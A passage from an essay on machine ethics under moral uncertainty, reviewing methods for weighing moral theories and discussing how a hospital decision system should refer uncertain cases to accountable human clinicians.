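Combining several models often raises accuracy whatever they were trained on, so the improvement doesn't show that weighing moral theories was the reason. The scenarios also excluded controversial subjects, on which the theories would be most likely to conflict. The deontology model's score for an action was the probability that it is permissible, not a measure of how serious a wrong it would be. Takeshita and colleagues rescaled the scores using only the actions under comparison, so for pairs of actions their method was close to a simple vote among the three theories.

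Other researchers have avoided comparing stakes. In *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023) used the choices of 51,122 players of the Moral Machine game to estimate how closely each person followed six moral principles. They then tested Borda voting, which needs only rankings. It seemed effective on average, but the results depended heavily on how the team had turned each principle into a formula. To measure years of life saved, for example, they assumed that every child was 10, every adult 35 and every older person 60, with a life expectancy of 85, so a child counted three times as much as an older person. They recommend caution with such systems until researchers have solved problems such as how to set the credences.

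*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) extends moral uncertainty to plans with several steps and uncertain outcomes. It lets the people affected rank the theories by priority, with ties allowed, instead of weighting them numerically. This avoids having to decide how much a concern under one theory counts against a concern under another, but a strict ranking can let a trivial concern under the first theory outweigh a grave one under the second.

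Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, keep using weights but adjust them to the situation. In their example, a robot starts with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. The robot has too little time to predict the consequences of one of its options, so Szabo and Modgil multiply utilitarianism's weight for that option by 0.1 and rescale, which gives 0.13 and 0.87. A hospital could likewise give less weight to predicted consequences when it knows little about the patient. But because the weights differ between options, the system can choose an action that is worse than an alternative according to every theory. Szabo and Modgil argue that this may be acceptable, comparing it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined, but a hospital would find such a decision very hard to explain to a family.

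### Who decides a referred case

Chow's rule assigns a fixed loss to a referral, whoever receives the case. That makes sense only if the person will probably decide better than the system. If a doctor reads Case A and also reaches a credence of 0.55, her decision has the same expected loss as the system's, 0.45, and the hospital has used her time as well.

A referral helps most when the person who receives it can find out a relevant fact. The expert in Case A who has a credence of 0.60 thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the brother already knows. If each mistake has a loss of 1, telling him without checking has an expected loss of 0.40. If the doctor checks first, she says nothing when he already knows, with no loss, and tells him when he doesn't, with an expected loss of 0.33. Checking therefore reduces the overall expected loss to 0.30, so it is worthwhile if the check itself adds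 a loss of less than 0.10.

When the remaining doubt is moral, the outcome may depend on who is on duty. Wilkinson cites a study of one intensive care unit in which some clinicians limited treatment 15 times as often as others. The decision was more closely related to which consultant was in charge than to the patient's diagnosis or other illnesses. A hospital that refers close cases to whoever is available may therefore replace a consistent rule with something closer to chance.

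Wilkinson argues that when professionals disagree about a lawful and accepted treatment, the patient's values should guide the decision, and clinicians should set their own moral views aside. On this view, the dissenter's low credence in Case B lowers the average, but it is a sign that the man should decide for himself, not a reason to keep him on the ventilator. The argument is less helpful in Case A, where respecting the patient's wishes could lead to her brother's death. An ethics committee is probably better placed than a single doctor to decide that case.

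The person who receives a referred case needs the authority and time to decide it, and has to answer for the decision. The managers who set the thresholds and the weight given to each kind of error remain responsible for the cases the system decides without referral. They are also responsible if they send one person so many cases that she can do little more than approve them.

It isn't clear whether showing this person a percentage would help. The nearest evidence comes from Takeshita and colleagues, who asked three philosophy PhD students to compare their system with Delphi. All three said neither system would help an expert in ethics, and two said neither would help anyone else, because the systems gave no reasons. This is a very small sample, and the students were judging verdicts and rankings, not percentages. Still, "0.55" gives a doctor even less to think about than a verdict does,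 unless she can also see why the experts hesitated.

A percentage could also influence her for the wrong reasons. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people changed their moral judgements after seeing only how others had voted. A doctor who reads "80 per cent of experts would permit this" may do the same. The hospital can guard against this by asking her to record her own judgement first. It could then show her each expert's credence and reasons, with a note that the numbers describe opinions.
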